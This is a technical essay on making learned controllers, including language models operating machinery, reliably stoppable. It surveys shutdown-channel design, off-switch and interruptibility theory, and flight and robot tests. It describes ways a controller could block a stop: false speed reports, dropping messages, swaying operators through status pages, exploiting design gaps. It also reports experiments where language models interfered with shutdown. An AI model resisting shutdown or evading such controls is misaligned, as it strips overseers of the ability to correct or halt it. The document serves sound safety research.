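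The sensor condition requires that the network cannot change a reading without changing the hazard. The network will still influence the readings, because it moves the robot and so determines what the scanner detects. For example, if the robot lifts a shelf off-centre and the chassis tilts by two degrees, the scanner's beam could be 7 centimetres higher at a distance of two metres, which may be enough to miss a person lying on the floor. A reviewer who checks only the wiring would not find this problem.

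The last two conditions can conflict when a person triggers the shutdown. An operator who needs two seconds to notice a danger and press the button adds 3 metres to the stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second. The half-second heartbeat timeout, the 0.2-second delay and the braking bring the total to about 5.2 metres. The button is therefore useful when a robot behaves strangely over several minutes, but only the scanner can protect someone standing close by.

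### How one shared component breaks the argument

Suppose the supervisor adjusts the depth of its inner zone to the robot's speed, and the designer saves the cost of a wheel sensor by taking the speed from the network's computer. Everything else is separate from that computer, including the scanner, the supervisor's computer and the motor contact.

At 0.3 metres per second, the robot needs about 10 centimetres to stop. If the network's computer reports that speed while the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, the supervisor waits until a person is 10 centimetres away to trigger a stop. The robot covers 30 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage, so it hits the person at full speed. The supervisor's log would still show a correct trip, because the supervisor followed its rules.

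The false report could come from a worn wheel or a programming mistake. It could also come from training, if the network learns to estimate speed and low estimates lead to faster deliveries. The reviewer does not need to know which cause is likely, because the design allows all of them.

To find components through which the controller could block a shutdown, the reviewer can list everything the motor contact depends on, then everything those parts depend on, until the list stops growing. The reviewer can then make a second list of everything the controller can write to, overload, disconnect or physically reach. Any part on both lists needs an explanation. The parts that designers overlook are often far from the stop itself, such as the server that distributes software updates to both computers.

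The same check applies to a language model that operates machinery. Perez points out that such a model only produces requests, and an ordinary program has to execute them before anything happens. Whoever controls that program's permissions can force a stop no matter what the model writes, so the program plays the same role as the motor contact. This no longer holds if the model can edit the program or obtain its passwords.

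### Who sends the heartbeat

The warehouse supervisor's two streams of heartbeats may look identical on the wire, but they protect against different things.

| Arrangement | What happens on silence | What keeps the robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| The network's computer sends heartbeats | the robot stops | the network's computer continues to send |
| The operator's station sends a command only when it wants a stop | the robot carries on | the command fails to arrive |
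| The operator's station sends heartbeats | the robot stops | the operator's station continues to send |

A heartbeat signal sent by the computer that runs the network is controlled by the same system it is meant to supervise. It shows at most that the computer is running, and it gives no one outside the robot a way to stop the robot.

A separate stop command works only if it gets through, so a controller that can jam or discard messages can block it. If the robot runs only while it receives authenticated heartbeats from the operator's station, discarding messages stops the robot. The heartbeats work like a lease, a permission that expires unless an outside party renews it.

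The outside party also has to decide to renew the lease, because automatic heartbeats continue after the operator has gone home. Requiring a person to press something at intervals, as on a train, is better but tedious. The arrangement is also weaker if the operator's only information comes from the learned controller. If the operator renews the lease because the robot's own status page shows no problems, that decision depends on the controller even though the hardware is independent.

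### Events that the controller cannot disable

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, provides a formal way to state the requirement that the controlled system must not be able to block a shutdown. The theory describes a machine by the sequences of events it can produce. A control mechanism restricts the machine by disabling some of the events that could come next. Events the mechanism can disable are called controllable, and all others uncontrollable.

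Ramadge and Wonham call the control mechanism a supervisor. To find out what a learned controller could block, the reviewer has to treat it as the supervisor and ask which events it can disable.

Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the robot can physically produce, including unfinished ones. Let *K* be the part of *L* to which a controller would restrict the robot, again including the beginnings of all its sequences. Ramadge and Wonham proved that some controller can enforce exactly *K* if and only if the following holds for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*:

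if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*.

Here *su* is the sequence *s* followed by *u*. In other words, a controller cannot exclude a physically possible event that it is unable to disable.

Suppose *K* contains only deliveries that nobody interrupts. A person could press the button after *start*, so the sequence *start, press* is in *L* but not in *K*. If *press* is uncontrollable, *K* fails the test and no controller can enforce it. If the button's signal instead runs through the network's computer, the relevant event is the signal's arrival at the supervisor, which that computer can disable. *K* then passes the test, so some program on that computer could keep the robot running until it has finished every delivery, although training might never produce such a program.

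Formally, the stop event σ must be uncontrollable for the learned controller, and *s*σ must be in *L* for every sequence *s* after which the robot is still running. Any behaviour that a controller can enforce then includes the possibility of a stop at every point. The second condition is necessary because a controller that cannot disable an event might still make it physically impossible. For example, the robot could drive along a wall with its only stop button facing the wall. The operator's heartbeat keeps a stop possible in this case because nobody has to reach the robot.

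The non-learned supervisor must also be able to disable every drive command after the stop event σ. The basic theory has no clock, so a stop that takes effect only after a thousand more movements would satisfy it. Timed versions add clock ticks as events and allow certain other events to be forced before the next tick, so a designer can specify that the brakes must engage within 0.2 seconds.

The theory takes the classification of events as controllable or uncontrollable as given. Whether the stop is in fact uncontrollable depends on the wiring, the keys and the brakes, which the seven conditions cover.

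### Ability and incentive

A controller that can block a shutdown may have no reason to. Much of the AI literature on shutdown is about such reasons, and it describes controllers as agents with beliefs and preferences. These terms need not imply an inner life. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that the agent only has to act as if it had beliefs and preferences.

Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of an agent whose preferences don't affect whether it shuts down. MuZero presumably doesn't represent the fact that people can turn it off and has no means of preventing it, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. If an agent can disable its off switch, the result also depends on its preferences.

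*Human Control* (2023) separates whether a person requests a shutdown from whether the agent obeys, using the diagram *D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*. The agent's first decision (*D*₁) influences the person's instruction (*H*), which influences the agent's second decision (*D*₂). That decision determines whether the agent and any subagents shut down (*S*), which affects the outcome's value to the person (*U*). An external shutdown channel connects *H* directly to *S*, so the agent no longer decides whether to obey. But the arrow from *D*₁ to *H* remains, so the agent can still affect whether anyone asks for a shutdown.

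### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that could disable its off switch would choose to leave it working. The robot can carry out an action directly, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the value to the person but is unsure what that value is.

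Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to the action being worth +10 and a 30% probability to it being worth −20. Acting directly is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The robot does not disable the switch because the person's decision contains information the robot lacks.

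The result depends on how well the person decides. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting directly if *e* is below 46%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only if *e* is below about 2%. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of a mistake by the person is a reason to bypass the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not have a large red off switch for the toddler to press.

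They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

π is the probability that the person allows the action, as a function of its value, and π′ is the slope of that function. E[π′] therefore measures how strongly the person's choice depends on the value. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, E[π′] is zero and the incentive cannot be positive.

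Making the robot less certain about the value of its actions would increase its incentive to leave the off switch working, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies is also less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the value of the robot's actions. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

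*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes a later version of the off-switch game in which both the person and the AI have private information. It shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer less often, even under ideal assumptions. A designer therefore cannot assume that better operator displays will make the AI more likely to accept a stop.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

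The agent in the off-switch game reasons about its switch. A simpler controller might learn to avoid stops only because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for trying to carry a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designer would prefer it to carry boxes.

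They examine two standard learning methods. Both estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward after action *a* in state *s*, with a discount factor γ for later rewards. After each step with reward *r* and next state *s*′, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all actions *a*′ the robot could take next.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

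Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the robot has two routes. The main route earns 1 per step, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A detour earns 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8. If interruptions remove the reward of the main route's second step at least half the time, the main route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa counts the forced actions and learns to take the detour, where nobody interrupts the robot. Q-learning uses the best next action instead of the forced one, so it still values the main route at 2. Sarsa also values it at 2 if the designer replaces the forced action in its target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

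The proof requires a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and a robot that tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a press always took effect in some state, the robot would never learn what happens there without it, and the proof would no longer apply. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press take effect only with a certain probability, which may approach 1 as learning continues. One permitted schedule is 1 − *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, with *c* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and 10,000 visits, one press in a hundred has no effect, more than twice the failure rate of the single, yearly tested channel.

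Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values. Developers often use such methods to train language models. Even where the result applies, it only keeps interruptions from biasing what the system learns. A robot whose learning is unaffected by interruptions has no reason to protect the shutdown button either, and might drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest route.

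### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems indicate why this is difficult.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and the probabilities of a press are then 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. If the agent values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, trying to prevent a press 9.4, and trying to cause one 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If it valued shutdown more than operation, it would try to cause one.

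The theorem does not require numerical values, but it has six conditions. The agent's preference between two prospects must not depend on what else is available, and its preferences must be transitive. It must prefer a higher chance of the better prospect, and be indifferent when probability shifts between prospects it considers equally good. It must think at least one step ahead, and it must care only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the act itself. The setting also assumes that the agent loses nothing by manipulating the button.

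This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers those with more facts. If each run yields zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it can rank any two prospects or consider them exactly equal, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a reason to influence the button.

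The third theorem concerns what an agent would sacrifice to avoid a press of the shutdown button. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow, and would rather continue tomorrow than shut down tonight. By transitivity, it would also rather give up the fact and continue with the better tomorrow than keep the fact and shut down tonight, so it is willing to sacrifice something to avoid the press. More patient agents will sacrifice more. The theorem doesn't establish how much a real attempt would require, so attacking a well-protected button might still take more than the agent is willing to give up.

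These conditions also suggest a possible solution. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long a run lasts, which means giving up complete preferences. The agents learned this well, but Thorstad objects that it makes them less effective. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and gives access to many more coins, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time. This neutrality is the intended effect for a shutdown, but Thorstad is right that people want the agent to keep working in some other situations.

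Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request changes the situation the first theorem describes. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about human wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying the request and resisting it, which violates the sixth condition. The argument is somewhat persuasive against the claim Thorstad is targeting, that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. It is less useful to someone reviewing a robot, because it depends on the agent having learned to care about requests, which the reviewer cannot confirm.

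A designer could also penalise the system for resisting shutdown. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that after a shutdown order, blocking it is always worse than some other option. According to Perez, they prove that no ordinary utility scale can guarantee this, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. They therefore give the stop absolute priority. A large finite penalty could suffice if rewards are limited and the agent knows that it is blocking a stop. But if an action has only a 1% chance of interfering with the stop, the expected penalty is only 15 when the full penalty is 1,500, and the reward for an ordinary task may well be larger.

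In controlled experiments, some language models have interfered with a stop mechanism they could reach. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour it examined to ambiguous instructions, which told the models both to finish a task and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown took precedence, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500. They also complied when told that a newer model would replace them. The team does not claim that such instructions work in general, and considers the results evidence of a risk of accidents more than of models pursuing their own aims. One commenter replied that clear instructions may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them.

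Whether an ambiguous instruction or a hidden goal caused the failure has limited importance for a shutdown channel, because either can block a stop just as effectively. A test of 1,000 runs without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3% for the wording and environment tested.

### Does an external channel make incentives irrelevant?

If the seven conditions hold, the controlled system cannot block a shutdown. In Thornley's first theorem, an external channel makes the probability of the shutdown button being pressed the same whatever the agent tries, so even an agent that strongly prefers to keep running gains nothing from interfering. In the off-switch game, an external channel removes the agent's option of bypassing the person. The argument from supervisory control theory covers every possible controller, including one whose only aim is to avoid being stopped.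 Perez similarly concludes from the experiments that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

One objection to the claim that a controller cannot block a shutdown is that the reviewer's list of what the controller can do may be incomplete. Suppose a gap in the design opens only after six particular choices in a row, each from ten options. A controller choosing at random would open it about once in a million attempts, or about ten times in ten million training runs. If the gap leads to a higher reward, training would reinforce those choices. A small oversight therefore matters more when the controller is rewarded for exploiting it.

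An external channel also doesn't prevent the controller from influencing people. The diagram in *Human Control* shows this influence as the arrow from the first decision to the instruction. A language model that writes the operator's status reports could make a shutdown seem unnecessary without touching the equipment. A controller can also make stopping disruptive. If a warehouse robot tends to wait in the narrowest part of an aisle, every stop blocks traffic, and staff will hesitate to press the button. Automatic triggers help with both problems, because a laser scanner triggers a stop regardless of the status reports or the delay it would cause.

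For the warehouse robot, it seems reasonable to rely on the shutdown channel and treat the network's incentives as secondary. The robot can only drive, steer and lift, so a reviewer can list the ways those movements might affect the stop. Nobody can produce such a list for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, and the agent may be spread over many servers. Its training then matters a great deal, but no method for removing the incentive to resist shutdown comes with a guarantee that a reviewer could verify for a large language model.

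Testing the shutdown channel with a well-behaved network would reveal little. A more demanding test replaces the network with engineers who have full access to its computer and are told to keep the robot moving after someone presses stop.

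## Tests of learned controllers under a supervisor

Most published tests put a learned controller, or a stand-in for one, under a supervisor and record how often the supervisor intervened and whether the system stayed within its limits. Such a test can show that the model used in a proof was wrong or that the supervisor switched away from the learned controller too late.

### A simulated rover and a simulated insulin pump

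In about 2019, Phan, Grosu and colleagues added retraining to Sha's design in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. After a switch to the backup controller, their neural network still generates commands, but these no longer reach the actuators. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training program uses the result to update the network. Commands that would have triggered the switch receive a large penalty.

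One of the two main test systems was a simulated rover, a disk 20 centimetres across that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it needed 20 centimetres to stop. The supervisor switched to the backup controller if the next command would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus 21 centimetres, or 41 centimetres at top speed. The backup controller braked, turned the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drove on. The network regained control once every obstacle was at least 81 centimetres away.

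The supervisor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, each started from a random point. In those 456 runs, the backup controller was in command for an average of 16 seconds, while the training program updated the network ten times a second. Phan and his co-authors then ran every version of the network without the supervisor from the same 1,000 new starting points.

| Updates after initial training | Runs with a command that would have triggered the switch | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
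|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Extending the initial training by three million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on places where the network had gone wrong. However, the obstacles were in the same positions throughout training and testing, so the network may have partly learned the map. Phan and colleagues say the network also performs well, though not perfectly, with obstacles in new positions.

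The other system was a model of a diabetes patient with an automatic insulin pump. An excessive dose can't be taken back, so the backup controller could only turn the pump off, and the supervisor had to trigger this before low blood sugar became unavoidable. The supervisor did not protect against high blood sugar, which would get worse with the pump off. The team deliberately stopped the network's initial training early. The supervisor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. In tests without the supervisor, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did. The paper attributes the improvement to 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with interventions in 250 runs if each intervention caused at least one update.

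A related experiment with an inverted pendulum compared two ways to train a network while a supervisor corrects it. In the first, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup controller's command and trained the network on that instead. In the second, it kept the network's own command as a training example, with a penalty, and ended the run safely. After a million training steps, with either of the two learning algorithms tested, networks trained the first way gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and those trained the second way in none. Training only on corrected commands apparently doesn't teach a network that its own commands were wrong.

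These results are useful evidence about training but weak evidence about the supervisor. The simulated systems behaved exactly as the supervisor's model predicted, so a correctly programmed supervisor was bound to succeed. The penalty also teaches the network to avoid the switch, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions not to affect learning. This is harmless if the network's only way to avoid the switch is to avoid the hazard. But the rover's 32 distance sensors have gaps between them, and the design assumes that no obstacle extends more than a centimetre further into a gap than the neighbouring sensors indicate. If a real obstacle did, a network trained with this penalty could learn to drive where the sensors miss it.

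### A delivery robot that must stay on the pavement

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared the same networks with and without a supervisor. Their simulated delivery robot had to stay within a metre of its planned path, because the pavement was about two metres wide. They trained one network fully, using recordings of conventional controllers, and stopped training another early so that it would drive unsafely. The backup controller was a simple steering rule with a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second. They ran each of eight controllers 30 times on each of two tracks, for a total of 480 runs. These are the results on the track with sharp corners.

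| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with supervisor | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Under-trained network | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Under-trained network with supervisor | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Backup controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

The supervisor kept both networks within the limit, which even the fully trained one had broken on its own. But on this track the supervised robot was hardly faster than the backup controller alone. One reason is that the backup controller stayed in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, the longest it had needed to settle in earlier simulations. On a smoothly curving track, the fully trained network was as fast with the supervisor as without it.

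The 0.94 metres exceeded the maximum calculated for the switching rule. From nearly 1.2 million simulations, the team had concluded that the robot would stray by at most 0.68 metres after a switch, but the random paths in those simulations did not include the worst cases that the track's sharp corners created. The robot stayed on the pavement only because the limit left some room for error. The team also drove a real robot with the under-trained network and the supervisor, but published only a video of that run and no measurements.

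*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a real robot. In most trials, the supervised controller was a conventional one, which the team made dangerous by reversing its steering commands. They drove the robot around circles of three sizes and injected five to ten faults in each configuration. They also varied how far ahead the supervisor predicted the robot's position before deciding whether to switch. The table gives totals across all circles and backup controllers.

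| How far the supervisor looked ahead | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The shortest setting, one control period, had been enough under the proof's model, which leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. At half a second, which had been enough in the more realistic simulator, the real robot still broke the limit three times. All three violations happened in trials where the supervisor could choose between two backup controllers, and they coincided with a direct switch to the faster one.

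With a 0.75-second prediction, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. A heavier load or wet pavement might require a longer prediction.

A neural network controlled the robot only in the last three runs, on an urban test track. The team had trained it to imitate a person steering the robot by hand. The supervisor looked 0.6 seconds ahead and intervened three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting switches at the start and end of the route caused by jumps in the planned path. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Jäger and colleagues conclude that the supervisor protected the robot from the network's errors. That may be true, but they report no runs of this network without the supervisor, so it is unclear whether the robot would have left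 the pavement.

They also measured how long the supervisor took to decide. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, a little over an hour of driving, the average was 0.028 milliseconds and the longest was 4.13. Both are short compared with the control period of 50 milliseconds, but the longest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and the team has not yet explained why. A supervisor has to meet its deadline every time, so the designer needs an upper limit on the decision time, and the longest time observed in an hour does not provide one. The robot carried a fairly powerful Intel processor, and a small safety computer would probably be slower.

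### The X-62A and its layers of protection

Anyone who tests a learned controller on an aircraft needs other protection until the new supervisor has been proven. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to test experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, its safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged in 2022, when they added computing power for machine learning.

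Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that after such a trip things still seem to go wrong at first, then slowly improve. He considers it very important that the school left the safety system alone, because doing so let the team give the aircraft to "completely unproven robots" while keeping every flight in the low-risk category, where a test is no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

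*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows how a new supervisor could fit into this arrangement. It analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind another. The test would use the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet, with three layers of protection.

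| Layer | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | distance to the other aircraft, edge of the permitted airspace | changes the network's command as little as possible |
| Envelope monitor | for example airspeed, load factor, angle of attack and the position of the control surfaces | disconnects the network and the filter and restores the aircraft's ordinary handling |
| Safety pilot | the first two layers and conditions they don't enforce, such as keeping the other aircraft in view | takes control by hand |

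Each layer has to operate within tighter limits than the layer that backs it up. The envelope monitor confines experiments to a small part of what the aircraft can do, so the safety pilot can still recover after a trip. The filter has to work within the monitor's limits, because otherwise a sharp turn to avoid a collision could trip the monitor and disconnect the filter mid-turn.

The layers are not fully independent of the network. Hobbs and colleagues list several conditions that could compromise the pilot, including distraction by the autonomous flight, disorientation and loss of consciousness under high acceleration. A violent manoeuvre by the network could therefore both trigger the envelope monitor and incapacitate the pilot who is supposed to take over. The limits on load factor (the acceleration felt on board, in multiples of gravity, or g) make this less likely.

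### Dogfights without use of the safety switch

In 2023, the school and the US defence research agency DARPA let machine-learning controllers fly the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the programme made 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently but did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

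These flights are good evidence that a learned controller can fly a demanding task in a real aircraft without alarming an experienced pilot. They are much weaker evidence about the supervisor, because Kohler, writing for the Air Force, does not mention how often the automatic trips disconnected the AI. If the trips never disconnected it, the flights didn't test them with a learned controller in command. Otherwise, it would help to know which limits the AI approached and how the aircraft recovered.

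The flights are also hard to treat as repeated trials of one system, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and no pilot had intervened, the chance of needing the switch on a flight could still be as high as 13%. A pilot can only help if there is time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

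### A human pilot who attacks the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, their supervisor that blends commands with a backup manoeuvre, in fourteen scenarios during five flights of the X-62A in September 2024, and published the results in 2026. A human pilot, not a learned controller, flew the aircraft. Because the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, these flights come closer to the demanding test in which people try to defeat the protection.

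In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two. In another test, the pilot flew straight at the edge of the permitted airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the edge, and for the next 25 seconds the pilot's attempts to roll towards it had little effect. The longest test described lasted ten minutes and combined this boundary with the altitude floor and a limit on load factor. The pilot tried several times to break these limits.

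Singletary and his co-authors report a 100% success rate, although the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced this limit only by capping the command, and the aircraft slightly overshot the commanded value. The designers could fix this by setting the cap a little lower. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A more abrupt handover would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. One combined test ended when the pilot took over from Guardrails, and the team doesn't explain why.

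This test provides some evidence about learned controllers, because Guardrails receives a commanded roll rate and load factor and does the same calculations whether they come from a person or a network. A pilot who knows the limits and tries to break them is probably a harsher test than a well-trained network that rarely approaches them. But a person moves the stick fairly smoothly, whereas a faulty network might reverse its command many times a second, and the supervisor's simplified model of the aircraft could be less accurate for such commands. The pilot also used only the stick to try to break the limits, and did not interfere with the sensors or the computer that ran Guardrails.

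Some of the tests also caused rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails was not designed to prevent. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. In *Bridging the Gap*, which addresses military airworthiness certification, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) argue that a supervisor can replace complete verification of a neural network, which could require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Their argument has the same restriction, since it covers only hazards that the supervisor's limits rule out. Every other hazard needs separate evidence and may go unnoticed until a flight test.

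### Taxiing and automatic ground-collision avoidance

An aircraft on the ground can stop, so taxiing is a much easier case for a supervisor. In 2020, engineers led by Darren Cofer at Collins Aerospace published a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline. They built the supervisor around ASTM F3269, the aviation standard that resembles Simplex, and used several kinds of monitor. They reported that the system stayed safe despite defects in the network. The result fits the idea behind the standard, but one demonstration with known defects does not show how often the monitors would miss an unknown one.

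The practice grew out of automatic ground-collision avoidance, which has a much longer record. This system predicts whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls its wings level and pulls it up. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace the research to the mid-1980s. The US Air Force introduced the system in its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 received it in late 2019. By about then, it had saved nine lives. The count has probably risen since, because both types of aircraft are still in service.

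The nine lives saved in ordinary service are stronger evidence than any of the test flights, because the emergencies were not staged. But the number doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, although the developers required that an automatic recovery not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance also comes from human pilots, who seldom oppose the recovery. Ground collisions often involve a pilot who is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high acceleration. An unconscious pilot gives no deliberate commands, and a disoriented one still wants to avoid the ground. A learned controller that misjudges its altitude might keep commanding a descent throughout the recovery, and might resume it as soon as it regains control. The record is therefore good evidence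 for the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre, but weaker evidence about when to return control.

Hook and Skoog describe a later design for a drone with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet, in which separate monitors check for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and the edge of the permitted airspace. Several small monitors are easier to verify than one large one, but they can call for different manoeuvres. The design gives priority to the monitor that reports the most serious consequence, and it ranks human life above the drone. This is more flexible than PX4's fixed ranking of actions, because landing on a crowd can count as worse than losing the drone. The presentation gives no test results for the design.

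### Cooling a data centre from the cloud

A cooling plant changes slowly, so a supervisor has time to check every command. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a learned controller that ran the cooling of Google's data centres from the cloud. Every five minutes, it received readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The controller then chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met a list of safety constraints.

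The learned controller sent its settings to the data centre's local control system, which checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller failed, the plant automatically returned to conventional control rules on site. Operators could also switch out of AI control at any time. The designers kept the learned controller within a narrower range of settings than the plant could tolerate, and accepted that this would reduce the savings.

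This arrangement meets part of what a reviewer would look for, because the final commands pass through a system that the learned controller doesn't run on, and cooling can continue without the cloud. Continued cooling is the right safe state because the servers would overheat if the plant stopped. However, the local check only catches settings that break one of its rules, so it would pass a setting that is acceptable by itself but wrong for a particular hot afternoon.

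Google and DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30% after some months of operation. DeepMind later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial facilities and reported savings of about 9% and 13%. These figures are evidence that the learned controllers were useful, but we can learn almost nothing about the fallback from them, because a controller can save energy for years without anyone needing the local rules. Better measures of the fallback would be how often local control took over, how long each handover lasted and how far the temperature rose in the meantime.

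### Cutting the link while the network is in command

None of the published results above includes a trial in which someone cut the operator's link or sent an unexpected stop command while a learned controller was in control. The tests differ in what pushed the system towards its limit, but in each the supervisor had to react to the controller's behaviour rather than to a lost signal.

| Test | In command | What pushed the system towards its limit | Interventions |
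|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover | neural network | errors left after training | in 456 of 10,000 runs |
| Simulated insulin pump | neural network | training deliberately cut short | in 250 of 10,000 runs |
| Robot on circular tracks | conventional controller | reversed steering | 305 |
| Robot on an urban track | neural network | a tight bend | 3 in three runs |
| X-62A dogfights | learned controllers | close combat | none by the pilot; automatic trips not reported |
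| Guardrails on the X-62A | human pilot | deliberate attempts to break the limits | several in some tests |
| Data-centre cooling | learned controller | ordinary operation | not reported |

The X-62A programme probably came closest to testing the override path. Somebody presumably disconnected the AI at the end of each exercise, so the path must have worked many times. But a planned handover in steady flight is easier than a stop in the middle of a turn. Hobbs and her co-authors list loss of communication as a scenario that could lead to a collision or to the aircraft leaving its permitted airspace. Yet their five flight-test objectives concern collision avoidance, the airspace boundary and how the network flies, and none involves cutting the communication link.

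If the proofs are right, this gap should not matter much, because a supervisor that always keeps the system inside the recoverable region can stop it safely at any moment, including when the link fails. This is still worth checking, because in the trials with the real delivery robot, a rule that was sufficient in theory let the robot stray eleven metres. Cutting the link would also test parts that played no role in those trials, such as the watchdog timer, the relay and the brakes.

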